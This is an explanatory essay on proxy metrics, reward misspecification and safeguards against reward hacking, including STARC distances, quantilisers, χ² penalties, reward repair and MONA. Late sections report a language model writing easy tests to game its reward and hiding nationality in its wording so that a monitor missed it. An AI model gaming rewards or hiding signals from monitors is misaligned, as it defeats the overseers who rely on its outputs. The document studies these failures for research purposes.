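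Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023) show in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* that ordinary estimation followed by optimisation beats decision-focused training when the model can represent the true pattern and there are enough data. Under those conditions, the chance that regret exceeds any given amount is never higher with ordinary estimation than with decision-focused training. Decision-focused training does better when the model can't represent the true pattern.

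Liu (2026), in the tutorial *Decision-Focused Learning*, explains that a decision loss filters out much of the information in the data. This helps a model that can't fit everything, but wastes data when the model can. If travel times really followed a straight line, trips with no lanes closed would help locate the whole line, including the point where it crosses 55 minutes. A model trained with a loss that ignores errors on those trips would have fewer observations from which to estimate that point.

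When data are plentiful, using least squares with the wrong kind of model is a more serious mistake than using a decision loss unnecessarily, because least squares may keep leading to the same bad decision however many trips the courier records. If the model is the right kind, regret shrinks towards zero under either method, so an unnecessary decision loss does less and less harm. With few data, the extra noise from a decision loss may be the greater problem.

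Combining the two losses could avoid some of this. *Prediction Loss Guided Decision-Focused Learning* (2025) reports that the combination gave lower and more stable regret in tests that included dividing budgets and choosing investments, even where each loss performed poorly alone. However, the method needs exact information on how the decision loss changes with the predictions, which isn't available for many problems.

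A model trained for one decision may also be worse at another. If roadworks lengthen the ring road to 72 minutes, a courier using the lower line goes through town when three lanes are closed, which takes 75 minutes. The least-squares line now picks the faster route every time. Lee and colleagues report that their method kept its advantage when they changed the constraints, so this failure is not inevitable. Anyone who expects the decision to change can keep the ordinary forecast and compare it with the one trained for the decision.

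Decisions can also guide which data to collect. Liu gives an example in which one route has a fixed cost and the other's cost depends on a condition that varies from 0 to 8. The better route changes when the condition is near 1, so observations between 0 and 2 are far more useful for choosing a route than observations spread evenly over the whole range. Similarly, the practice would examine messages on which the three programs disagree, since messages on which they all agree can't change how the programs rank.

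The decision may also be a choice among agents. *DT²* (2026) trains a simulation to rank a given set of policies correctly. Most earlier decision-focused work on agents instead trained a model so that the policy that performed best in it would also do well in reality. The practice only needs to compare three programs, so its problem is the kind *DT²* addresses.

### Minimum requirements

People who can't agree on a weight sometimes set a limit instead. The practice might consider only programs with at most four misses per 1,000 messages and buy the one that takes the least nurse time, which would be Steady.

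The limit still implies a weight. If the practice lowered the limit to three, only Careful would qualify, and the practice would spend 400 more minutes to prevent three misses. Anyone who knows these results and prefers a limit of three to a limit of four is treating a miss as worth at least 133 minutes.

A limit also makes the result depend more on chance. If misses are rare and independent, a program that averages five per 1,000 has a 44% chance of meeting a limit of four in a single trial, and one that averages exactly four has a 37% chance of exceeding it. As with any pass mark, a supplier gains nothing by reducing misses from four to one.

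Limits can do worse damage when people's jobs depend on them. *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (Thomas and Uminsky, 2020) describes how, in the 2000s, some English hospitals met targets for emergency department waiting times by cancelling operations to move staff there, keeping patients waiting in ambulances outside, or putting trolleys in corridors and calling them beds. Official figures showed that hospitals saw 90% of patients within four hours, but only 69% of patients surveyed said they were seen in that time. The paper also notes that under Soviet production targets, a sensible director would exceed the plan by 5% but never by 25%, presumably because the next plan would then demand more.

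A minimum requirement is most useful where a trade really isn't acceptable, such as a legal duty, and where someone independent can check it.

### Sets of several metrics

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics without combining them into one score. They cite the argument that several metrics are harder to game at once. The law firm Clifford Chance, for example, replaced billable hours with seven criteria for bonuses, including mentoring and quality of work. SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company, measured performance over three different periods so that staff couldn't gain just by moving results forward.

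A second metric can also reveal that the first has failed. Wells Fargo, an American bank, treated the number of products each customer held as a sign of a lasting relationship, and pressed staff hard to raise it. Staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. Counting the accounts that customers used would probably have revealed the problem much sooner.

But people still have to make a decision from a set of metrics. If a fourth program made 110 false alarms, 60 handovers and 5 misses, the practice could reject it without any weights, because Careful does better on all three counts. None of the original three programs is better than another on every count, so someone has to weigh misses against nurse time. Clifford Chance also has to turn seven criteria into one bonus. If nobody states the weights, each manager may use different ones, and staff will try to guess them.

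Several metrics can also omit the same outcome, as OpenAI's checks did before it released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Thomas and Uminsky therefore want evaluators to add first-hand accounts and to involve the people the system affects. A patient who has stopped writing to the practice because the replies confuse her won't appear in any count of messages, but she can explain why she stopped if someone asks. Such accounts are better for finding missing outcomes than for estimating how common they are, since the people who reply may not be typical.

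### Writing down the reasons

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose that developers keep a written record of what a system optimises and why, including the alternatives they considered, what they expect the system to do, and what evidence would prove them wrong. Developers would update the record as the system changes, because a system in use can alter the conditions it was designed for. In one of their examples, routing programs recommend the same short cut to drivers, who then congest a Californian town. The same traffic prediction could be used to choose the fastest route or the one that uses least fuel, so documenting only the prediction model would leave out the choice of objective.

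The practice could record, in half a page, the five minutes, the two minutes and the value of a miss, along with who chose them. It would also note that the estimate of 143 minutes rests on one hospital admission and that the choice of program changes at 37.5 and 133 minutes. It could commit to reconsidering after the next admission, or if nurses begin to need ten minutes for a false alarm.

A record makes a bad weight easier to find but doesn't correct it. Designers may leave out embarrassing alternatives or write the reasons after the decision. The proposal also works only if someone reads the updates and has the authority to act on them. Gilbert and colleagues illustrate the format with systems such as Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3. These examples show that people can write such reports, but not that the reports reduce harm. Stating in advance which result would change the decision is probably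 the most useful part, since anyone can later check whether that result occurred.

### Measuring the distance between two reward functions

When both a proxy and the true reward function are available, as in a simulation, researchers can compare them directly, but subtracting one from the other doesn't work. Suppose a robot cleans one room each day, and the true reward is 1 point for the attic, 2 for the bedroom and 6 for the kitchen. One proxy gives these rooms 12, 14 and 22 points, and another gives them 2, 1 and 0. The second proxy's numbers are closer to the true ones, but it ranks the rooms backwards. The first proxy is twice the true reward plus 10, so it always leads to the right choice.

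A good distance should therefore ignore changes that can't affect which policy is better. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, draw on a result that identifies all of them, for a given environment and discount factor *γ*. Two reward functions rank every policy the same way exactly when some combination of these three changes turns one into the other:

- **Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
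- **Potential shaping** gives each state *s* a number *Φ*(*s*) and adds *γΦ*(*s*′) − *Φ*(*s*) whenever the agent moves from *s* to *s*′. The house-selling agent's point for starting to negotiate, which it had to give back on stopping, was a bonus of this kind.
- **Redistribution over next states** changes the reward for each possible result of an action but keeps the action's average reward the same. If a corridor leads to an east or a west lobby with equal probability, paying 10 for either lobby is equivalent to paying 20 for the east one and nothing for the west.

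EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues introduced in 2020, measures the distance between two reward functions after removing the effects of potential shaping and scaling. It first converts each function to a standard form, which is the same for all functions that differ only by shaping. Then it calculates the correlation *ρ* between the two standardised functions over a chosen distribution of states and actions. The distance is √((1 − *ρ*)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

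STARC distances also remove redistribution over next states, which requires data on how the environment behaves. One version replaces each reward with

E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) − *V*(*s*) + *γV*(*s*′)]

where *V* is the value function of some fixed policy and the average is over the next states *s*′. It then divides the result by its overall size and measures the distance between the two standardised functions.

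For the cleaning robot, if the fixed policy picks rooms at random, the first step amounts to subtracting the average reward. The true rewards become −2, −1 and 3. Dividing them by their length (the square root of the sum of their squares) gives about −0.53, −0.27 and 0.80. The first proxy gives the same three numbers, so its distance from the true reward is zero. The second proxy's distance is 1.97, close to the maximum of 2.

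Skalse and colleagues prove that a small STARC distance limits regret. Let *R*₁ be the true reward function and *R*₂ the proxy, and let *J*₁(*π*) be the total discounted true reward that policy *π* earns on average. If the proxy ranks *π*₂ at least as high as *π*₁, then

*J*₁(*π*₁) − *J*₁(*π*₂) ≤ *U* × (max *J*₁ − min *J*₁) × *d*(*R*₁, *R*₂)

The left side is the true reward lost by switching from *π*₁ to *π*₂ when the proxy scores *π*₂ at least as high. The bracket is the difference in true reward between the best and worst policies, and *U* is a constant that doesn't depend on the two reward functions. If the best and worst policies differ by 100 points, *U* is 2 and the distance is 0.05, no such switch can lose more than 10 points.

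Conversely, some switch that the proxy favours or is indifferent to provably loses at least a fixed multiple of the distance. A large STARC distance therefore means that the worst-case loss is large, although a particular agent may never make that switch.

EPIC has a weaker guarantee. Its limit on regret grows with the size of the true rewards, not with the difference between the best and worst policies. Large shaping bonuses can make the rewards big while hardly changing that difference, and the limit then allows regret as large as the whole difference. But EPIC doesn't depend on how the environment responds to actions, so one calculation applies to many environments.

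In a test on 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments, EPIC had a correlation of 0.778 with regret, compared with 0.856 for the comparable STARC distance. Measuring size differently raised STARC's correlation to 0.873. One variant of EPIC had a correlation of only 0.052, so some details matter a great deal.

Estimating the distance in a larger environment was harder. On a simulated robot arm, two reward functions that differed only by potential shaping should have had a distance of 0, but the estimate was about 0.90. Random errors probably caused this, because the calculation adds up absolute differences, which errors can only increase. The estimates still put four altered reward functions in the expected order, with the reversed reward farthest away at 1.71. They could therefore help to choose between proxies, but they are too inaccurate to use in the formula for regret.

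The larger limitation is that these distances require the true reward function, which people who rely on a proxy don't have. Researchers can get round this by testing a learning method instead of a particular proxy. They choose a reward function, generate simulated human judgements from it, train a reward model on those judgements and measure the model's distance from the original function. The test's validity depends on whether the simulated judgements resemble real ones.

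### Does reward-model accuracy predict results?

Developers of language models usually test a reward model by its accuracy, the share of test pairs in which it gives the higher score to the answer people preferred. A reward model with high accuracy can still make rare errors that optimisation makes common. The earlier reward model that overrated false reassurances would misrank only about two in 1,000 random pairs of replies.

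Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, compared reward models' accuracy with the quality of the resulting policies in an artificial setting. The two had a weak positive correlation, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to policies of quite different quality. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on how they measured accuracy.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, identified one reason why a more accurate reward model may not produce a better policy. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, but training also depends on the size of the gap. They proved that if a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the answers a language model tends to write, training is very slow, even if it ranks them perfectly. A less accurate reward model with more widely spread scores can then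 produce a better policy in the same time. Their experiments, on models with up to 8 billion parameters, supported this.

Suppose each question has a good answer worth 1 and a bad one worth 0, and the language model starts out equally likely to give either. Reward model X is right about every pair but separates the two answers by only 0.01. Reward model Y is right about 90% of pairs and separates them by 1. With the earlier formula for optimisation pressure and *λ* = 4, the results are:

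| | Accuracy | Average true value after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model X | 100% | 0.51 |
| Reward model Y | 90% | 0.89 |

With a hundred times the pressure, X would reach 0.98 while Y would stop at 0.90, so which reward model is better depends on how long the developer trains. Multiplying X's scores by 100 would solve the problem here, but not for a reward model that separates answers widely on some questions and barely on others.

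Razin and colleagues also showed that a reward model can give clearly different scores to one language model's answers but nearly equal scores to another's. A single accuracy figure therefore can't rank reward models for every language model. Accuracy is still useful for rejecting very poor reward models. To choose between good ones, developers should use each candidate to score answers from their own language model, train the model on each for a short time, and have people judge the results. This takes more work and, as Skalse and colleagues note, a bad result may come from the training method instead of the reward model.

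### Does a benchmark measure what it claims to?

A benchmark has construct validity if its scores reflect the quality that people use them to judge, such as "medical knowledge" or "programming ability". Validity depends on the claim that the scores are used to support, as well as on the test. SWE-bench Verified may rank coding models reasonably well, but METR's review by maintainers was strong evidence that its score is not the share of a model's work that is ready to merge.

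Thomas and Uminsky describe a failure of validity in a model that predicted later strokes from medical records. Among the strongest predictors were accidental injuries, benign breast lumps and colonoscopies, none of which makes sense as a cause of stroke. The records showed who had received a diagnosis, which depends on whether people can afford a doctor, take time off to see one and get the right tests. The model was largely identifying people who use a lot of health care. Testing it on held-out records of the same kind would only have confirmed its accuracy, but examining a random sample of people for signs of stroke could have exposed the fault.

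One useful way to test a metric is to compare it with other measures. In 1959, Donald Campbell, known for Campbell's law, and the psychologist Donald Fiske argued that a test should agree with other ways of measuring the same quality, and agree less with measures of different qualities. Suppose programs' scores on a benchmark of clinical judgement correlate at 0.4 with doctors' ratings of the same programs and at 0.9 with their scores on a reading test. The benchmark then probably measures mostly reading, even if its questions look medical.

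A tester can also alter something that should matter, or something that shouldn't, and see whether the score changes. Automatic essay graders in at least 22 American states have relied mainly on features such as sentence length and vocabulary. They give good marks to computer-generated nonsense with many sophisticated words, which is clear evidence that they don't measure the quality of an argument. For the practice, a tester could rewrite an urgent message in plainer words, or add a polite paragraph to a routine one. Neither change should affect how a program sorts the message.

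The most direct evidence comes from what happens in use. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing results before and after release and using any difference to correct the earlier test. For instance, if AI-written code works but its users often misunderstand it, the benchmark should also test whether people can read the code. In medicine, reports collected after the release of COVID-19 vaccines revealed cases of heart inflammation and led to a warning and a changed dosage for males aged 12 to 17.

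The practice could record every missed message for six months after installing Steady. If the program misses 4 in 1,000, as it did in the trial, the trial gave a good estimate of the miss rate. If it misses 12, the practice should find out whether the trial messages were unusual or patients have changed how they write. The practice would also learn more about what happens when a message is missed, and could update the estimate that depended on one admission.

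The quality a metric measures may need redefining. Weidinger and colleagues point out that car safety once concerned mainly drivers' errors, later included how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, and in Europe now also includes the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A test that was valid for an older definition still measures safety in that sense accurately, but it misses part of what people now mean by the term.

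Few evaluations have collected this kind of evidence. Weidinger and colleagues cite a review that found that fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI as of December 2023 accounted for how people interact with the systems, and fewer than 10% considered the wider context. Cost is one obstacle. Running HELM, a broad set of benchmarks, on 30 models in 2022 cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and took 20,000 hours of processor time for open ones. Those figures cover only generating the models' answers, not finding out what happened to anyone who relied on them.

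## What can be done when the right weights are unknown?

The medical practice could set weights because its staff could list the possible errors and estimate how bad each one would be. The delivery robot's designers couldn't do this for the blocked fire exit, because nobody thought of it until the robot had blocked it. An agent with a metric like theirs can still do less harm if it treats the metric as evidence of what people want, optimises it less fully, avoids changing its surroundings, or lets people correct the metric or approve each step. Each of these approaches needs some other knowledge in place of the missing weights.

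### Reading the metric as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, whose robot has to reach a target across dirt and grass. Her reward function favours short routes and penalises grass but not lava, because her test maps contain no lava and she never thought of it. A robot that follows this reward function literally will drive into lava if the shortest route leads there.

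Under inverse reward design, the robot estimates which true objectives could have led Alice to write what she wrote. It assumes that she tends to choose proxies that work well on her test maps, so the probability that she picks a given proxy is proportional to

e^(*β* × true value of the resulting behaviour on the test maps)

where *β* measures how good she is at designing reward functions.

Suppose Alice chose between a proxy that penalises grass and one that ignores it. If grass matters, the resulting robots earn rewards of 3 and 1 respectively on her maps, and with *β* = 1 she includes the penalty with probability e³/(e³ + e¹), or 88%. If grass doesn't matter, they earn 3 and 4, because detours waste time, and she includes the penalty with probability 27%. A robot that initially considered both cases equally likely would infer from her penalty that grass matters with probability 0.88/(0.88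 + 0.27), or 77%. With *β* = 3, it would be 95% sure.

Alice's choice of proxy doesn't change the robot's beliefs about lava, however, because the robot would have behaved the same way on maps without lava whatever weight the proxy gave it. CoinRun's training levels likewise couldn't separate "reach the coin" from "go right", but this robot stays uncertain instead of settling on one possibility.

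The robot then has to act on that uncertainty. If lava might be worth +10, 0 or −10 with equal probability, the average is 0, and a robot that maximised the average would drive straight through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot picks the route with the best worst case, so it goes round. The worst case has to be measured against a reference point. If standing still counts as zero under every candidate objective, the robot moves only when moving is better under all of them. In their tests, comparing each route with the robot's average behaviour on the training maps worked best.

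On simulated maps with 5% lava, this robot entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally. It also avoided lava in a harder version of the test, where it received only 50 numbers describing each square and had no label for lava. Both robots did worse when the proxy relied on a program that classified every square as dirt, grass or target, partly because that program could mistake lava for the target.

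The method treats a pot of gold the same way as lava if Alice's maps had neither, so the robot also avoids unfamiliar things that are good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will need to ask Alice follow-up questions.

A wrong model of the designer can do more damage. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) takes as known the proxy, the other proxies the designer could have chosen, and how the agent would behave under each. The robot also has to know where the designer tested them. Suppose a detour loses 3 points, crossing harmful lava loses 10, and the robot wrongly believes that her test maps contained lava. With *β* = 1, it calculates a 0.09% chance that she would have left out a lava penalty if lava were harmful, and a 95% chance if it were harmless. Since her proxy has no such penalty, the robot goes from even odds to more than 99.9% sure that lava is safe.

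Consistent human mistakes could also mislead the robot, because the model treats a designer's mistakes as random. If designers regularly forget slow consequences, the robot will infer from each omission that they don't care about those consequences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their error model is simple and that the robot's starting list of objectives must include something close to the true one.

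### Choosing among the better options

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a different safeguard, the quantiliser, for agents whose proxy omits something important. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash.

A quantiliser starts from a base policy that chooses each action *a* with probability *π*₀(*a*). It ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the best ones until their base probabilities add up to *q*, and chooses among those in their original proportions. No action therefore becomes more than 1/*q* times as likely as before. If *c*(*a*) is any cost that is never negative, then

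expected cost = Σ *π*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ Σ (*π*₀(*a*)/*q*) × *c*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × (expected cost under the base policy)

The guarantee holds even for harms nobody has thought of. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally likely policies, a maximiser always picked the one disaster. A quantiliser with *q* = 1% chooses among the disaster and 99 helpful policies, so it has a 1% chance of disaster and an expected true value of 0.485. Moderate optimisation pressure, which worked best in that example, did about as well.

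However, the guarantee depends on how safe the base policy is. If surgeons make a fatal slip once in 1,000 operations, a quantiliser with *q* = 1% could make it once in ten. The increases in probability also multiply when the agent quantilises each step separately. With *q* = 1/2 and ten steps, a particular sequence of actions could become 1,024 times as likely. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), which studies agents whose observed reward can be wrong, finds that regret bounds for quantilising agents depend heavily on assumptions such as how common high-reward states are.

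### Staying near the base policy

KL penalties protect against rare disasters less well than a quantiliser does, because they depend only on the logarithm of how many times more likely an action has become. The χ² (chi-squared) divergence averages that ratio itself and subtracts 1, so it rises much faster when a rare action becomes common. The quantiliser above has a KL divergence of ln 100, or 4.6, and a χ² divergence of 99. The table shows how likely the disaster could become if each divergence were limited to that value.

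| Limit | Highest possible chance of the disaster |
|---|---|
| KL divergence of 4.6 | 57% |
| χ² divergence of 99 | 10% |
| No policy more than 100 times as likely as before | 1% |

The difference is even larger with heavy-tailed errors. The earlier policy that reached a reward above 10,000 once in 1,000 times has a KL divergence of only 0.02 but a χ² divergence of about a million.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend a χ² penalty that compares how often the two policies reach each state and take each action there. The usual penalty compares only the probabilities of actions in each state. Suppose a robot has a 1% chance each minute of entering a lift it can't leave, and a new policy raises this to 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' action probabilities is only about 0.004 a minute, but the chance that the robot is stuck after 100 minutes is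 87% instead of 63%.

They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of *r*, above zero, over the states and actions that the base policy produces. If we measure gains over the base policy in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ (1/*r*) × [proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × χ²)]

The proof splits the proxy into *r* times the true reward and a remainder. Under the base policy, the remainder has a variance of 1 − *r*², and a change of policy can raise its average by at most its standard deviation times √χ². With *r* = 0.8 and χ² = 1, that limit is 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.9 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.375, while a proxy gain of 0.5 guarantees none. The paper also proves that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can rule out a loss in every environment.

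They tested the idea in simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin treatment and a robot watering tomatoes. In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed. An agent without a penalty raised it by blocking a slip road so that cars already on the motorway moved freely. The table gives the median true reward, where higher is better.

| | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Insulin (thousands) | Tomatoes |
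|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | −57.4 | −29.6 | −599 | 2.4 |
| Base policy | −2.3 | −12.3 | −72.6 | 5.9 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.3 | −12.2 | −73.4 | 6.3 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.2 | −11.2 | −47.6 | 9.2 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.9 | −2.7 | −43.4 | 8.5 |

With insulin, the new penalty achieved about 86% of the improvement that training on the true reward did, and the KL penalty achieved none. In the pandemic, the new penalty achieved only 11%. For a chatbot that writes a single reply, comparing states is equivalent to comparing actions, and χ² scored 16.94 against 16.81 for KL. That difference is within the variation between runs.

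These figures overstate how well every penalty would work in practice, because they show each at its best strength, which the researchers found using the true reward that a designer can't see. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, restates the recommended strength as the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − *r*²). That is 0.44 standard deviations if *r* is 0.9 and 0.87 if it is 0.5, but the designer has to estimate *r* without seeing the true reward. The new penalty did at least perform well over a wider range of strengths in Laidlaw and colleagues' tests.

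The guarantee also excludes any state that the base policy never reaches. It would rule out the robot that stacked blocks slowly but reliably if the base policy were a person who stacks them quickly. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that in some environments the bound can't confirm any improvement even though a better policy exists. An agent relying on the bound would then keep the base policy.

### Penalising unrequested change

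An agent could also leave unchanged whatever its metric doesn't include, as one of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's results requires. But this depends on a definition of what counts as a change.

Relative reachability compares the states an agent could still reach after an action with those it could have reached by doing nothing. A state *N* steps away has a reachability of *γ*^*N*, with *γ* just below 1, and a state the agent can never reach has a reachability of 0. Breaking a vase gets a large penalty because the agent can no longer reach any state in which the vase is whole.

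Penalizing an agent for making states unreachable can't work if every difference counts equally. A robot that crosses a room moves dust that it can never put back exactly, so the original state becomes unreachable whether or not the robot also breaks a vase. To distinguish the two cases, a measure has to give the vase more weight than the dust. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) defines a distance *δ* between states and counts a state as reachable to the degree e^(−*δ*) if the agent can only get within *δ* of it. If displaced dust has a distance of 0.01 and a broken vase has a distance of 5, the original state is 99% reachable after the dust moves and 0.7% reachable after the vase breaks. These distances are weights on differences, and someone still has to choose them.

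Under attainable utility preservation, designers give an agent auxiliary goals and penalize any action that changes how well it could pursue them. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the penalty is the sum of the absolute changes in attainable value relative to a baseline action such as waiting, multiplied by a strength *λ*. Designers can also divide the sum by the total attainable value under the baseline.

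Suppose the delivery robot can push a crate into a corner for good or take a longer route.

| | Delivery reward | Attainable on goals 1, 2 and 3 | Penalty before *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 10, 8, 6 | 0 |
| Push the crate | 1 | 10, 2, 3 | 9/24 = 0.375 |
| Go round | 0.8 | 9, 8, 6 | 1/24 = 0.042 |

The robot goes round the crate if *λ* is above 0.6. But if the designers had given it only goal 1, the penalty would be zero for pushing the crate and 0.1 for going round it. The choice of auxiliary goals therefore determines which changes count.

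The auxiliary goals may not need to be chosen carefully. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that attainable utility preservation produced cautious but effective behaviour in small grid worlds even when these goals were random. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) suggests that this happens because an agent that stays able to pursue arbitrary objectives often stays able to pursue the correct one. But random goals can only refer to what the agent's description of the world includes, so if the description leaves out fire exits, none of the goals will depend on them.

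The penalty uses absolute changes, so it also counts improvements. This discourages an agent from acquiring capabilities that would help with its auxiliary goals, but it also penalises a robot for mending a broken lift. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* replaces the fixed *λ* with one that adjusts as the agent runs, and offers guarantees on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. These guarantees presumably cover only outcomes that somebody can recognise as undesirable.

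### Repairing the metric

People can often recognise a bad result even if they couldn't have predicted it. Designers already rely on this ability when they watch an agent misbehave, edit its reward function and train it again. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* automates the process. In each round, the agent trains on the current proxy, and people compare records of its behaviour with records from a reference policy. A neural network then learns a correction to add to the proxy.

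Many corrections would fit the same comparisons, so the method favours small ones. It is designed to leave the proxy unchanged where its rankings matched people's. Where they differed, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the score of the better one. This suits proxies that overrate something, such as one that counts tomatoes as watered when the robot is only standing in a sprinkler.

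The paper proves that total regret over *T* rounds grows roughly in proportion to √*T*, so 100 times as many rounds cut the average regret per round to about a tenth. This result assumes that the true reward is a linear function of known features, and it applies to a variant that deliberately explores uncertain behaviour. The experiments used a version without this exploration. The paper also proves that once this version's policy stops changing between rounds, that policy is at least as good as the reference policy. However, this proof requires error-free comparisons that cover every pair of possible records, while the experiments used noisy ones.

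In the four simulated settings that Laidlaw and colleagues used, repair matched or beat every alternative within the number of comparisons allowed. The alternatives included learning a reward function from scratch and using Laidlaw and colleagues' penalties with the original proxy. Repair worked even when the reference policy was random, whereas a penalty for leaving that policy would hardly improve on it. However, the comparisons came from the true reward function, not from people. In the insulin simulation, results eventually got worse when training on the repaired reward continued for longer than it had during repair.

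Repair also comes after a failure. That is acceptable in a simulator, where a blocked slip road harms nobody, but less so for an agent already at work. Repair doesn't help if people can't tell that the result is bad.

### Approving each step in advance

An agent may also learn to make its results look good. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a remedy for plans that do this over several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. Under MONA, the agent maximises only

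immediate reward + approval

for the current step, where approval is an overseer's forecast of how useful the step will be later. The agent gains nothing now from setting up a trick that pays off later, unless the overseer approves of the set-up.

In one experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. For example, easy and demanding tests might both earn 0.9 for being correct, while the program passes all of the easy tests but only half of the demanding ones. Ordinary training would then give easy tests a total of 1.9 and demanding tests 1.4. MONA would score both choices at 0.9, so the model would have no reason to make its tests easier. In the experiment, ordinary training did lead to easy tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better programs, as judged by separate tests.

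In another experiment, the model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided from the rewritten text. In the invented data, the correct decision always matched nationality but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing the same facts more favourably for a Welsh applicant than for an English one, and a monitor missed it. When the model was trained with MONA, its decisions didn't depend on nationality.

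The approval has to come from a forecast, because the hidden signals returned when Farquhar and colleagues had a fixed copy of the model finish the task and used its result as the approval. This conflicts with Liang and colleagues' advice to collect ratings after people have seen the outcome. The better choice seems to depend on which judgement the agent can distort. Hindsight helps a shopper who has the television at home and can check its resolution, but an overseer who sees only the loan model's excellent record would reward the hidden signal.

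When the overseer can't foresee where a step will lead, the agent loses good strategies as well as bad ones. In 2016 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol, "Move 37", that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would struggle to learn such a move, since nobody would have approved it. In Go this would be only a loss, because the rules define winning exactly. When the objective is uncertain, a step the overseer can't understand might be brilliant or might exploit an error in the reward.

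The forecast doesn't have to be very accurate. In a grid world, agents given noisy approval could still do the task without cheating if they also planned a few steps ahead for themselves, but planning too far ahead brought the cheating back. MONA doesn't stop an overseer from approving a single harmful step, such as a flattering reply. Farquhar and colleagues advised against using it for the systems of early 2025, which they considered to have limited potential for harm.

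### What each method must already know

These methods depend on prior knowledge in different ways, as the example of the blocked fire exit shows. Suppose the base policy comes from human porters, who block the exit on 1% of their trips.

| Method | What it must already know | The fire exit |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse reward design | Where the designers tested the metric and how they make mistakes | The robot avoids the exit if it knows that the test building had none |
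| Quantiliser with *q* = 10% | A base policy that does little harm | The robot blocks it on at most 10% of trips |
| Reachability penalty | Which changes matter, and by how much | Almost no penalty, because the robot can move away again |
| Reward repair | How to recognise a bad result | The robot stops after someone sees the blocked exit and objects |
| Step-by-step approval | How to recognise a bad step beforehand | The robot stays away if the overseer knows the exit is there |

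A reachability penalty does badly here because it measures whether the robot can undo a change, while the harm depends on whether a fire breaks out in the meantime. It would do much better at preventing a broken vase, which the robot can't undo. Reward repair requires the least from people when failures are easy to see and do little harm, since people only have to compare two results. If even one failure is unacceptable, repair comes too late, and the choice is mainly between relying on an overseer's foresight and relying on a trusted base policy. For a new task, there may be no such policy.

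Combining methods doesn't always help. In the repair experiments, adding a penalty for departing from the reference policy increased the number of comparisons the method needed in every setting except traffic, probably because the reference policies weren't good enough to stay close to.
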